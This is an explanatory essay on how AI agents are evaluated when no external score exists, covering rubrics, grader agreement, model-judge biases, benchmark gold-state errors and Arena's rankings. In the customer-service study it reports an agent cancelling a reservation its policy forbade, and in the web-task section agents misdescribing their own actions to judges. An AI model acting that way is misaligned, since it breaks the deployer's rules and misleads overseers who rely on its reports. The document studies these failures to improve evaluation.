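# Evaluating AI agents when no external score exists, and who decides what a good answer is

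## What an external score is and what replaces it

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a set of files or a terminal. People evaluate agents to decide which ones to build, buy or trust. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the procedure as setting the agent tasks, checking what it answers or does, and turning the result into a score. Checking is easy for some kinds of work and very hard for others.

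Suppose someone asks an agent to prove a theorem and then to write a research paper worth publishing. The agent can write its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Anyone who runs the checker on the same file gets the same result, whatever they think of the proof. No such program exists for the paper. A good paper might report a surprising experiment, organize a muddled literature, or show that a popular method does not work. The task is open-ended because nobody could list every acceptable paper. Somebody has to decide what a reader should look for, and then somebody has to read the paper and judge it.

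Even for a theorem, a checker such as Lean can confirm only that the proof holds. People have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving, or worth proving again in a form a computer can check. In 2026 dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool over it. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so its truth was not in question.

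### External scores and their degrees

An external score is determined by something other than the evaluator's judgement of the answer, such as a proof checker, a test that a program passes or fails, or a measured outcome like a sale or a recovery. But people still choose what determines the score. A programmer writes the tests. A benchmark's creators record the gold answer, which is the answer or final state they consider correct, and an agent that reaches a different good result fails. A score is therefore less external when people settled more of the verdict in advance and could reasonably have settled it differently.

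With Lean that is very little, though more than nothing, because a person or a model has to write the statement that the proof is supposed to establish. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns readers to run some tests on AI-written code before taking "checked in Lean" to mean that the theorem is correct. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the post's author counts around 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code omits the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4.

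In benchmarks for customer-service agents, the designer writes a task and records the database state that a correct agent would leave behind, and a scoring function compares that state with the real one. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, observes that people do not test such functions because they treat them as the definition of success. Chen audited the function in a widely used benchmark called τ-bench. The function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution, and it does not restore the agent's version afterwards. This does not affect the benchmark's own runner, which has already read the agent's result by then. But Chen's software scored each session again after it had ended, so it read the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. Replaying the recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success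 rate over 4,320 sessions from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first, so the original ranking was wrong even though nobody had judged any answers.

An agent is graded from outside when someone other than the agent gives the verdict, based on what the agent produced and did: the final text, its tool calls and the state of the files. The agent's own statement that it has finished the job does not count. An outside grader in this sense need not be independent of the agent's developer, and can be one of the developer's employees or another of its models. An external score makes independent grading easy. Buzzard needed only Anthropic's code and a computer. Nobody can rerun a developer's opinion of a research paper in that way, so an outsider who doubts it can only form another opinion.

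### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty decades before anyone built AI agents. They call a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978, and they call the challenge of telling the two apart the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give definitions that carry over well. An oracle *D* takes a record *a* of what someone put into a system and what came out, and returns true or false (or, for some records, nothing). Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know except in trivial cases. Then:

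- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: everything it accepts really is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: it accepts everything that is right.

Lean is a nearly sound oracle for whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, but it is far from complete because it rejects correct proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. A single gold answer for an open-ended task is also badly incomplete, and this does more harm because good work that its writers did not think of gets zero. A lenient reader makes the opposite error, passing fluent work that is wrong.

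Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. In 317 of them, the oracle came from a formal specification, in 245 from some other artefact such as an earlier version of the program, and in 76 from obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56 dealt with cases with no automatic oracle. The last resort in those cases is a person, who judges the output using informal expectations, norms and knowledge of the field.

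That neglected situation is now the normal one for much of what people ask of agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent may answer the same query differently on two occasions and acceptably on both, and that what is acceptable can depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead. A tester can respond by expecting less of all oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a heuristic, useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading. On that view, a test suite and a panel of experts are the same kind of tool, and a tester should ask how often each one misleads and in which direction. That view seems right but incomplete, because it assumes that a right answer exists, and for a research paper people may disagree about *G* itself.

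### Five choices behind a score

Without an external score, whoever designs the evaluation has to choose the tasks, the criteria, the weights, the grader and the way of combining the marks. An external score takes care of the grading and most of the criteria, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should explicitly define what they want to measure before they build the instrument, so that people outside machine learning can dispute the definition. Researchers often seem to skip this step, which leaves their choices implicit in annotation guidelines and scoring code. Much depends on these choices, even for a single request such as "write a briefing on this merger".

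When the task is to write a briefing on a merger, the designer has to specify which merger, who the reader is, and what material the agent receives. The material determines whether the agent needs to read well, given the merger agreement and three years of accounts, or search well, given only two company names. A board member about to vote wants a recommendation, a competition lawyer wants market shares, and an employee of the smaller company wants to know about jobs, so the best briefing for one would disappoint the others.

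**Criteria.** Suppose the briefing should be useful to the board member. No one can grade "useful" until it is made more specific. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how product teams evaluate language models in practice, one practitioner defined it as "saves money or improves quality". For the merger, it might mean that the briefing gets the price and the financing right, names the main regulatory risk and fits on two pages. Such a list, often with points attached, is called a rubric. The idea comes from educational measurement, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) requires the criteria to be explicit, organised, independent of one another and open to reproducible checking. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level work, most tasks have between 15 and 40 such checkpoints. A language model drafts them from the prompt and an expert's reference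 answer, and at least one other expert in the field reviews the finished set. A briefing loses no marks for omitting something the rubric doesn't cover, so if no checkpoint mentions jobs, a briefing that ignores 4,000 redundancies can still get full marks.

**Weights.** The experts behind *Xpertbench* also mark each checkpoint as essential, important or optional. Weights of this kind can decide the winner by themselves. Here are two invented briefings, marked out of ten on three criteria:

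| | Accuracy | Regulatory risk | Brevity | Equal weights | Weights 50/30/20 | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Briefing B | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5 |

B wins if all criteria have equal weight, but A wins if accuracy counts for half and brevity for a fifth, even though neither text has changed.

The **grader** is the user, expert, rule or model that assigns the verdict. The choice matters because graders can differ. A competition lawyer and a banker, for example, may well disagree about which regulatory risk is the main one. Wallach and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a project that counts demeaning statements in a model's output. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the linguistic patterns, members of the groups concerned know what it is like to receive such statements, and crowdworkers cost less than either. A model judge,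 which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output (often called LLM-as-a-judge), costs even less but makes errors of its own. The designer can also drop the rubric and ask for a pairwise comparison, in which the grader decides which of two briefings is better without giving either an absolute grade. The grader still applies criteria and weights, but nobody else can inspect them.

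**Combining.** Averaging the marks lets elegant prose make up for a wrong purchase price. A designer who thinks that one serious failure ruins a briefing could instead take the lowest mark, as in the last column of the table, and B would win again. The designer faces the same choice when combining results across the whole test. Averaging over a hundred mergers favours an agent that is often brilliant but occasionally disastrous, while counting the briefings without a serious error favours a duller, steadier one.

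### Reliability and construct validity

When human or model judgement replaces an external score, the graders should at least agree. Reliability is the degree to which repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. The obvious measure, the percentage of identical verdicts, can overstate reliability considerably.

Suppose two graders read the same 100 briefings. Each passes 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 72. Now imagine two graders who never open a briefing and pass 80% at random. They would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect from chance:

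κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The graders' agreement was poor. Each gave 20 briefings a failing grade, but they had only six of those in common, and chance alone would produce four.

Statisticians estimate chance agreement in different ways. The Brennan–Prediger version of kappa assumes that random graders would use every category equally often, so chance agreement with two categories is 50%. With that assumption, the same 100 pairs of verdicts give a kappa of 0.44. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this version to measure agreement between the expert reviewers in their survey of 445 language-model benchmarks. They report a mean of 0.524 on the 46 papers that two people coded. That figure is not comparable with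 a Cohen's kappa from another study.

Graders can also agree closely and be wrong together. If two graders both like long briefings, they will give consistent marks, but the marks will measure length. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its designer says it measures. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) concludes from recent research that rubrics can give reliable measurements without validity, and cites a warning that agreement between judges does not establish validity. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) reports a customer service case in which a model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's gold scoring on only 56.2% of the same episodes.

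Psychologists worked out how to handle this when they tested for traits like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that testers must investigate construct validity whenever no single criterion is accepted as fully adequate to define the quality. The tester then has to argue from a pattern of evidence. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds, and most clearly apply to the merger briefing. Experienced bankers should find the criteria sensible (face validity). The scores should roughly track those from a different method that people already have reason to trust (convergent validity), and should not simply track word count (discriminant validity). Boards that received high-scoring briefings should run into fewer surprises after the deal closes (predictive validity). Collecting this evidence is slow, and only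 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any for their benchmark.

### Taste or measurement

One could conclude from all this that an evaluation without an external score reflects only its designer's taste. Each of the five choices can change the winner, and nothing outside the evaluation shows which choice was correct. Barr and colleagues grant that, from a purely philosophical point of view, human oracles could be called sound and complete, but correctness would then be a subjective assessment. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring similarly wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." Defining quality the same way would settle the dispute about what makes a good briefing, but the evaluation could then claim to measure only performance on one designer's list.

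Boring meant the sentence as a starting point until further observation allowed a wider definition. He had also noticed that the differences between people stay about the same when they take a different intelligence test, which is hard to explain if each test reflects only its author's preferences. The opposing position starts from this kind of observation and holds that structured judgement can measure something real even when no external score exists to confirm it. Cronbach and Meehl defend it with the history of the thermometer. At first, people could only feel that some things were hotter than others. They found that a column of mercury rose and fell roughly in step with that feeling, that observers agreed on its readings, and that using it made physical regularities such as melting points look more orderly. Kinetic theory eventually explained why. By then the thermometer had replaced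 touch, which had been the first reason to trust it. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and later trusted it over the teachers.

The disagreement is partly empirical. If users, physicians and working professionals design their evaluations separately and still rank the same agents in the same order, or if their scores predict results that none of them graded, taste is a poor explanation. It is a good one if the ranking changes with every new designer and nothing outside the evaluations favours one ranking over another. Agreement among designers would not be conclusive, because they might share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Thermometers also had two advantages that evaluations of a merger briefing lack, since a theory later explained why they worked, and the temperature of a room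 does not depend on who wants to know it.

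## Customer-service agents: one set of episodes, four graders

Customer service seems easy to evaluate because the company has written rules, the agent works in a database that records every change, and anyone can look up whether a flight was cancelled. Im used this setting to test whether different graders reach the same verdict on the same work.

The tasks came from tau2-bench, the successor to the τ-bench whose scoring function Chen audited. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request. The agent replies with messages and uses tools that read or write the company's database. A policy document in ordinary English states which changes the agent may make and under what conditions. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too, but Im used only the airline and retail domains. Two OpenAI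 models, gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. They did every task three times in each of four software configurations, which differed in the safeguards around the agent. This produced 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation with one customer.

### A forbidden cancellation

In one airline episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead it calls the tool `cancel_reservation`, the database records the change, and the conversation ends politely.

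The benchmark's scoring fails the episode because the gold state still contains the reservation and the final database does not. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the benchmark can also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts. A model judge, gpt-4.1-mini, passes the episode after reading the transcript with the agent's tool calls, but without access to the gold state or the policy.

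Im also ran the same judge with the full policy document in its prompt. This version passed all 11 forbidden writes that human annotators later confirmed in a sample of the episodes.

The remaining grader is a rule that Im calls the boundary evaluator. It uses no model and checks only whether the task called for a database write and whether one occurred. An episode passes if both are true or both are false. The cancellation task called for no write, but the agent made one, so the episode fails and the rule labels it a "premature commitment".

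### How the verdicts compare

The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the gold state only 56.2% of the time. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the gold comparison, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that passed it.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of the episodes it graded. A grader that passed every episode unread would have matched the gold state 53.4% of the time, almost as often as the judge did. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the gold state is about 0.07, barely above chance. The high pass rate also inflates the judge's consistency, because two random graders that each passed 96% of episodes would agree on about 92% of them.

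To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the gold state or any grader's verdict. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to write to the database or to refrain. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The gold comparison agreed with the annotators on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 81.8% of episodes, the write rule in 76.6%, the judge with the policy in 62.2% and the judge without it in 58.4%. In 39.9% of all episodes, the judge without the policy passed work that the annotators failed. It made the opposite mistake in 1.8%.

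Im had shortened long transcripts for the judge, which could have hidden the evidence. So the judges graded the 120 episodes again with full transcripts, and two stronger OpenAI models joined them:

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
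| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| Gold comparison | 0 | 9 |

The full transcripts made almost no difference to gpt-4.1-mini, which had passed all 11 forbidden writes when given shortened transcripts. The strongest judge, gpt-5.6 Sol, still passed 6. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right, a problem that a company would miss if it tested the judge only on bad episodes.

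### What each grader could see

The judge without the policy was unlikely to catch the forbidden cancellation, because it had a record of a request, a tool call that fulfilled it, and a satisfied customer, but not the rule that made the call wrong. A judge with the policy has that rule, but it still has to find the right clause, look for the relevant facts in the tool results, and conclude that the agent should have refused. The two weaker models mostly failed to do this.

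The gold comparison doesn't have to apply the policy because the task's author already did so and stored the conclusion. The write rule uses only one part of that conclusion, whether the author's list of correct actions contains a write, so it can't distinguish a correct write from an incorrect one. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about writing was wrong, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The gold comparison caught 40 of the 53, and gpt-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34.

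The rule's perfect score on forbidden writes is also less informative than it seems. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the agent made a write not among the gold actions. The rule fails every episode with such a write, so it could not have missed any of the 11. The gold comparison had a similar advantage, since an unwanted write normally changes the final database. The judges' failures and the rule's few false alarms are more informative.

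A deployed service has no gold actions to check against. Im suggests that companies specify in advance whether each type of request calls for a write. This would work for questions about baggage allowance, which never call for one, but not for cancellations, where the right response is a write or a refusal depending on the customer's ticket and the time of booking. Someone would have to apply the policy to each case, which is the task the judge was supposed to take over.

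### How a model judge works

To run a model judge, a program prompts a model with instructions, the material to grade and a required format for the verdict. The model replies, usually with some reasoning, and the program extracts the verdict. In Im's study, the judge graded each episode twice, giving a pass or fail and a reason each time. If the two verdicts differed, the episode counted as a pass. Other designers ask the judge to compare two outputs or give it a rubric.

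The judge relies on text that includes the agent's own account of its work, and that account can mislead it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with labels from six experts on 1,302 records of agents using websites. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted that. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. None of the judges reached 70% precision, so experts had failed more than 30% of the work that each judge passed. Im found the same leniency in a different setting.

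Researchers have also documented biases unrelated to whether the work succeeded. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second, longer answers, or answers they wrote themselves. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this last bias self-preference. The measured sizes of these biases vary widely between judges.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen was among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Swapping the two answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs, and on 17% in a harder benchmark.

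**Length.** In the same study, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) got a different result. It compared answers with versions expanded to almost three times their length, written so that an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version.

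These sizes depend heavily on the test. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias and an order bias of 12.5 points. Soumik found a length bias of +0.24 and almost no order bias, using pairs of identical answers and allowing ties. A claim that order or length bias has disappeared therefore holds only for the kind of comparison used to test it. The largest bias in Soumik's tests was a preference for text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

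Evidence on self-preference is more mixed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts it at 10–25%, based on earlier research, and recommends using a judge from a different model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images tend to score their own answers higher. But when Soumik showed judges answers from Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer those from their own family.

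### What the usual repairs fix

Randomising the order gives each agent the favoured position about equally often, so the bias largely cancels out over many comparisons, but it doesn't correct any single verdict. A designer who needs individual verdicts can run the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts contradict each other, though this doubles the cost. In Soumik's tests, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points. Combining it with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points.

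A panel of several judges can average out errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when model judges rated how verbose an answer was, their ratings correlated with its raw length at 0.87, against 0.44 for human raters. More judges of the same kind would agree with each other, but their ratings would still mostly reflect length.

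None of these fixes would have helped much with the forbidden cancellation. Order could not matter because the judge read one transcript at a time, and asking again would not help because the judge nearly always gave the same verdict. Self-preference may have contributed to the leniency, since the judges and agents all came from OpenAI, and Im's design cannot rule this out. Using a judge from another company would remove that suspicion, but that judge would lack the same information unless it was given the policy.

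### How much the study can support

With only eleven forbidden writes, the judges' error rates are very uncertain. If a judge passes 6 of 11, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 23% to 83%. That interval assumes the episodes are independent, which they aren't, because Im's agents attempted every task 24 times. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that gpt-4.1-mini misses most forbidden writes than it does for any exact figure for gpt-5.6 Sol. It also cannot show that the write rule is as good as gpt-5.6 Sol. Im found no significant difference between them in judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but the interval for the difference runs from 14 points in the rule's favour to 8 points in the judge's.

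The human labels are also open to dispute. One annotator was the study's author and the other worked at the same company. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on the decision to write. On policy compliance it was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on a criterion and labelled all the episodes again. They disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 episodes and settled those cases in a meeting. Im left out the settled cases to check whether the results depended on them. Ten forbidden writes remained, and both versions of the judge passed all ten. The ranking of the graders changed only on policy compliance, where none of them had done better than a rule that always answers "compliant". The study therefore gives little evidence about which grader best detects policy violations.

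All the agents and judges came from one vendor, and the main judge was a small model from April 2025. Better judges will probably miss fewer forbidden writes, as gpt-5.6 Sol already did. The policy document's effect on its grading is harder to blame on weak models. The same model went from fairly balanced errors to failing most correct work after a change in its prompt, and a company without human labels could not have known which version to trust.

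### The gold state is also a choice

Im's table is also reason for caution about the gold state, which failed 9 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. Either the annotators overlooked something in those nine or the gold state was too narrow.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the original τ-bench because its database check provides "unambiguous success criteria". But *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the benchmark's gold answers break its own policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails some tasks. In one retail task, the gold answer exchanges an item for itself, although the policy requires exchanging it for a different option. In one airline task, the gold answer sends a $150 certificate for a delay to a customer who wants to keep the reservation unchanged, although the policy allows compensation only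 after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation.

Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page. The listed problems include gold answers that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. An agent that correctly refused would fail those tasks, the reverse of Im's example. Tasks with correct gold answers can also mislead. When the right response is to refuse, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

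People have fixed many of these errors. Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version of τ-bench. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, included fixes from outside contributors in the benchmark's successor, τ³-Bench. Barres, the lead author of tau2-bench, dates τ³-Bench to March 2026.

Even when the gold state is correct, comparing the final state against it doesn't check how the agent got there. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the agent cancels without looking up the booking time and the customer was telling the truth, the final state is correct. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often this happens on a corrected version of the airline tasks. They converted the policy into code that shows which facts an agent must look up before each kind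 of write, then searched the records for those lookups. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of episodes in which the agent wrote to the database ended in the correct state even though the agent had skipped a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead counted individual writes in successful episodes, and found that an ordinary agent had skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of them in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail.

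Whether a skipped check counts as a failure depends on whether the customer or the airline is judging. The customer got the cancellation they were entitled to, but the airline has an agent that will also cancel for the next customer, who may be lying. Scoring by the final state adopts the customer's view, and Im's annotators came close to it when they agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. Counting skipped checks also depends on researchers' choices. Rabinovich and colleagues added the tool for looking up a flight's status, which was the check agents skipped most often, though they also accepted other lookups that gave the same information.

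Grading against gold answers can also reject good work, and Lù and colleagues found that this happened often on web tasks. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the episodes that experts considered successful. In one task, the user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. When the rules passed an episode, experts agreed 83.8% of the time. In oracle-problem terms, the rules were fairly sound but very incomplete, whereas the model judges passed more of both the successful and the failed episodes.

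This changed which agent looked better. These are the success rates of two of the agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites:

| Who graded | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| The benchmark's rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under the rules and with GPT-4o as the judge. Its lead was only a few tasks in both cases. The order under the rules was also the reverse of the experts' on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks, so the disagreement between the rules and the experts is less likely to be due to chance.

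Faulty scoring does not always change a ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a computer's command line. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). One possible explanation is that a broken task lowers every agent's score by about the same amount, while a rule that requires an exact phrase takes more points from agents that answer in full sentences.

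## Arena: users' votes and reactions as the score

In Im's airline episode, the agent cancelled the reservation as the passenger asked, which was a failure only because of the airline's policy. A real passenger would have had no reason to complain. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, lets users like that passenger decide what counts as good work. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later called itself LMArena. Its users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons of AI answers by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

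### From votes to ratings

In the original method, a visitor to the site types a request, perhaps for help with a letter to a landlord. Two models answer, and the visitor sees both letters side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one letter or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the names. This is a pairwise comparison without a rubric, so one voter may prefer a firm letter and another a polite one, and neither has to explain the choice.

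The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the platform, point out that this ignores the strength of the opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that gives each competitor one rating, *R*. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

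P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A 100-point gap makes the exponent −0.25, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. A 200-point gap gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%.

Suppose model A wins 70% of its votes against an opponent rated 1100, while model B wins 45% against an opponent rated 1300. The formula puts A at about 1247 and B at about 1265, so B ranks higher although it loses more often. With hundreds of models and millions of votes, no set of ratings reproduces every result exactly, so a program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

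These ratings are purely relative. If every model improved equally, or got equally worse, the ratings would stay the same. A single rating also averages over voters who may want different things. If lawyers prefer model A and students prefer model B, the order depends on how many of each group vote.

### What a voter can tell

Anyone can vote. The site is free for individuals and, by Arena's count, draws tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The method's main advantage is that these people judge answers to their own requests. The person who asked for the letter knows whether it should start a dispute or avoid one, while an outside grader would have to guess. New requests also arrive every day, so the test can change as people use models for different things.

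Voters can usually tell whether an answer covers the whole request, has the right tone and is easy to follow. If they asked for a web page, they can open it and click around. They are much less able to check a statement about tenancy law, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Arena says that checking claims by hand is slow and laborious, so votes may not reflect whether an answer is correct.

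Votes also don't measure how good the answers were. A narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one, and Arena notes that a tie can mean two strong answers or two weak ones.

In Arena's first months, its founders found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But models made more obvious mistakes then. Arena's engineers now describe the differences between strong models as increasingly subtle, and amateurs and experts are more likely to disagree about subtle errors than obvious ones. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so competes with Arena, compares Arena's method to choosing a medical system by asking which doctor the average internet user would vote for after listening for two seconds. The early agreement with experts suggests that this is too harsh as a general verdict.

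### Correcting votes for style

Arena has responded by changing what the ranking counts as quality. One correction, called style control, deals with the worry that people vote for long or neatly formatted answers whatever they contain. The statistical model gets extra terms for differences in style. In simplified form, the chance that A wins then depends on

(*R*_A − *R*_B) + *β* × (*s*_A − *s*_B)

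where *s* measures a feature such as length and *β* is its estimated influence on votes. If longer answers tend to win whoever wrote them, *β* is positive, and the program attributes part of a wordy model's success to length. The remaining rating estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same style.

Style control can take away credit that a model has earned. An answer may be longer because it covers a second legal remedy that the other answer missed, and a table may make a comparison easier to understand. Arena acknowledges that rewarding style is not a mistake in itself, since a good answer has to communicate well. The more serious concern is that polish hides errors, which style control does not detect.

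### Adding a check on facts

On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on checking answers directly for errors. Arena takes a random sample of its two-answer comparisons, which it calls battles, and uses software to break each answer into individual claims. The software keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. For example, it keeps the statement that the US president is 82 years old, but discards the statement that the president is doing a good job and a sentence from a story about a boy who likes UFOs.

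Several AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that people have already fact-checked, so that claims rated at 80% should turn out true about 80% of the time. By July Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from roughly 170,000 battles. In the ordinary text ranking, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were spread randomly, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, so the share is likely to be lower.

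The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. Arena sets the scale so that these verdicts vary about as much as human votes. The program then looks for one set of ratings that fits both kinds of verdict:

total error = (1 − *w*) × error on votes + *w* × error on factual verdicts

The full version also includes a small penalty that keeps ratings from becoming extreme. Arena's default for *w*, the factuality weight, is 25%.

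In an invented example with two models, voters prefer A's answers 58% of the time, but A wins only 30% of the factual verdicts. With just two models, the fitted result is close to a weighted average of the two percentages. If the factual verdicts have a weight of 25%, A's combined share is 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 30 = 51%, and A leads by about 7 rating points. At 35%, it is 0.65 × 58 + 0.35 × 30 = 48%, and B leads by about 12. With the same votes and verdicts, the order flips at a weight of roughly 29%.

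Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains the default weight of 25% as a balance. At that weight, a model that gets many facts wrong cannot rank near the top, but preferences still count for most of the score. Arena also describes its fact-checking as "very pedantic", and says that few people would swap a helpful answer that is 90% true for a nearly empty one that is 100% true. These reasons support a weight somewhere in the middle, but they would support 20% or 35% equally well. Users have to switch the factual ranking on, and they cannot change the weight.

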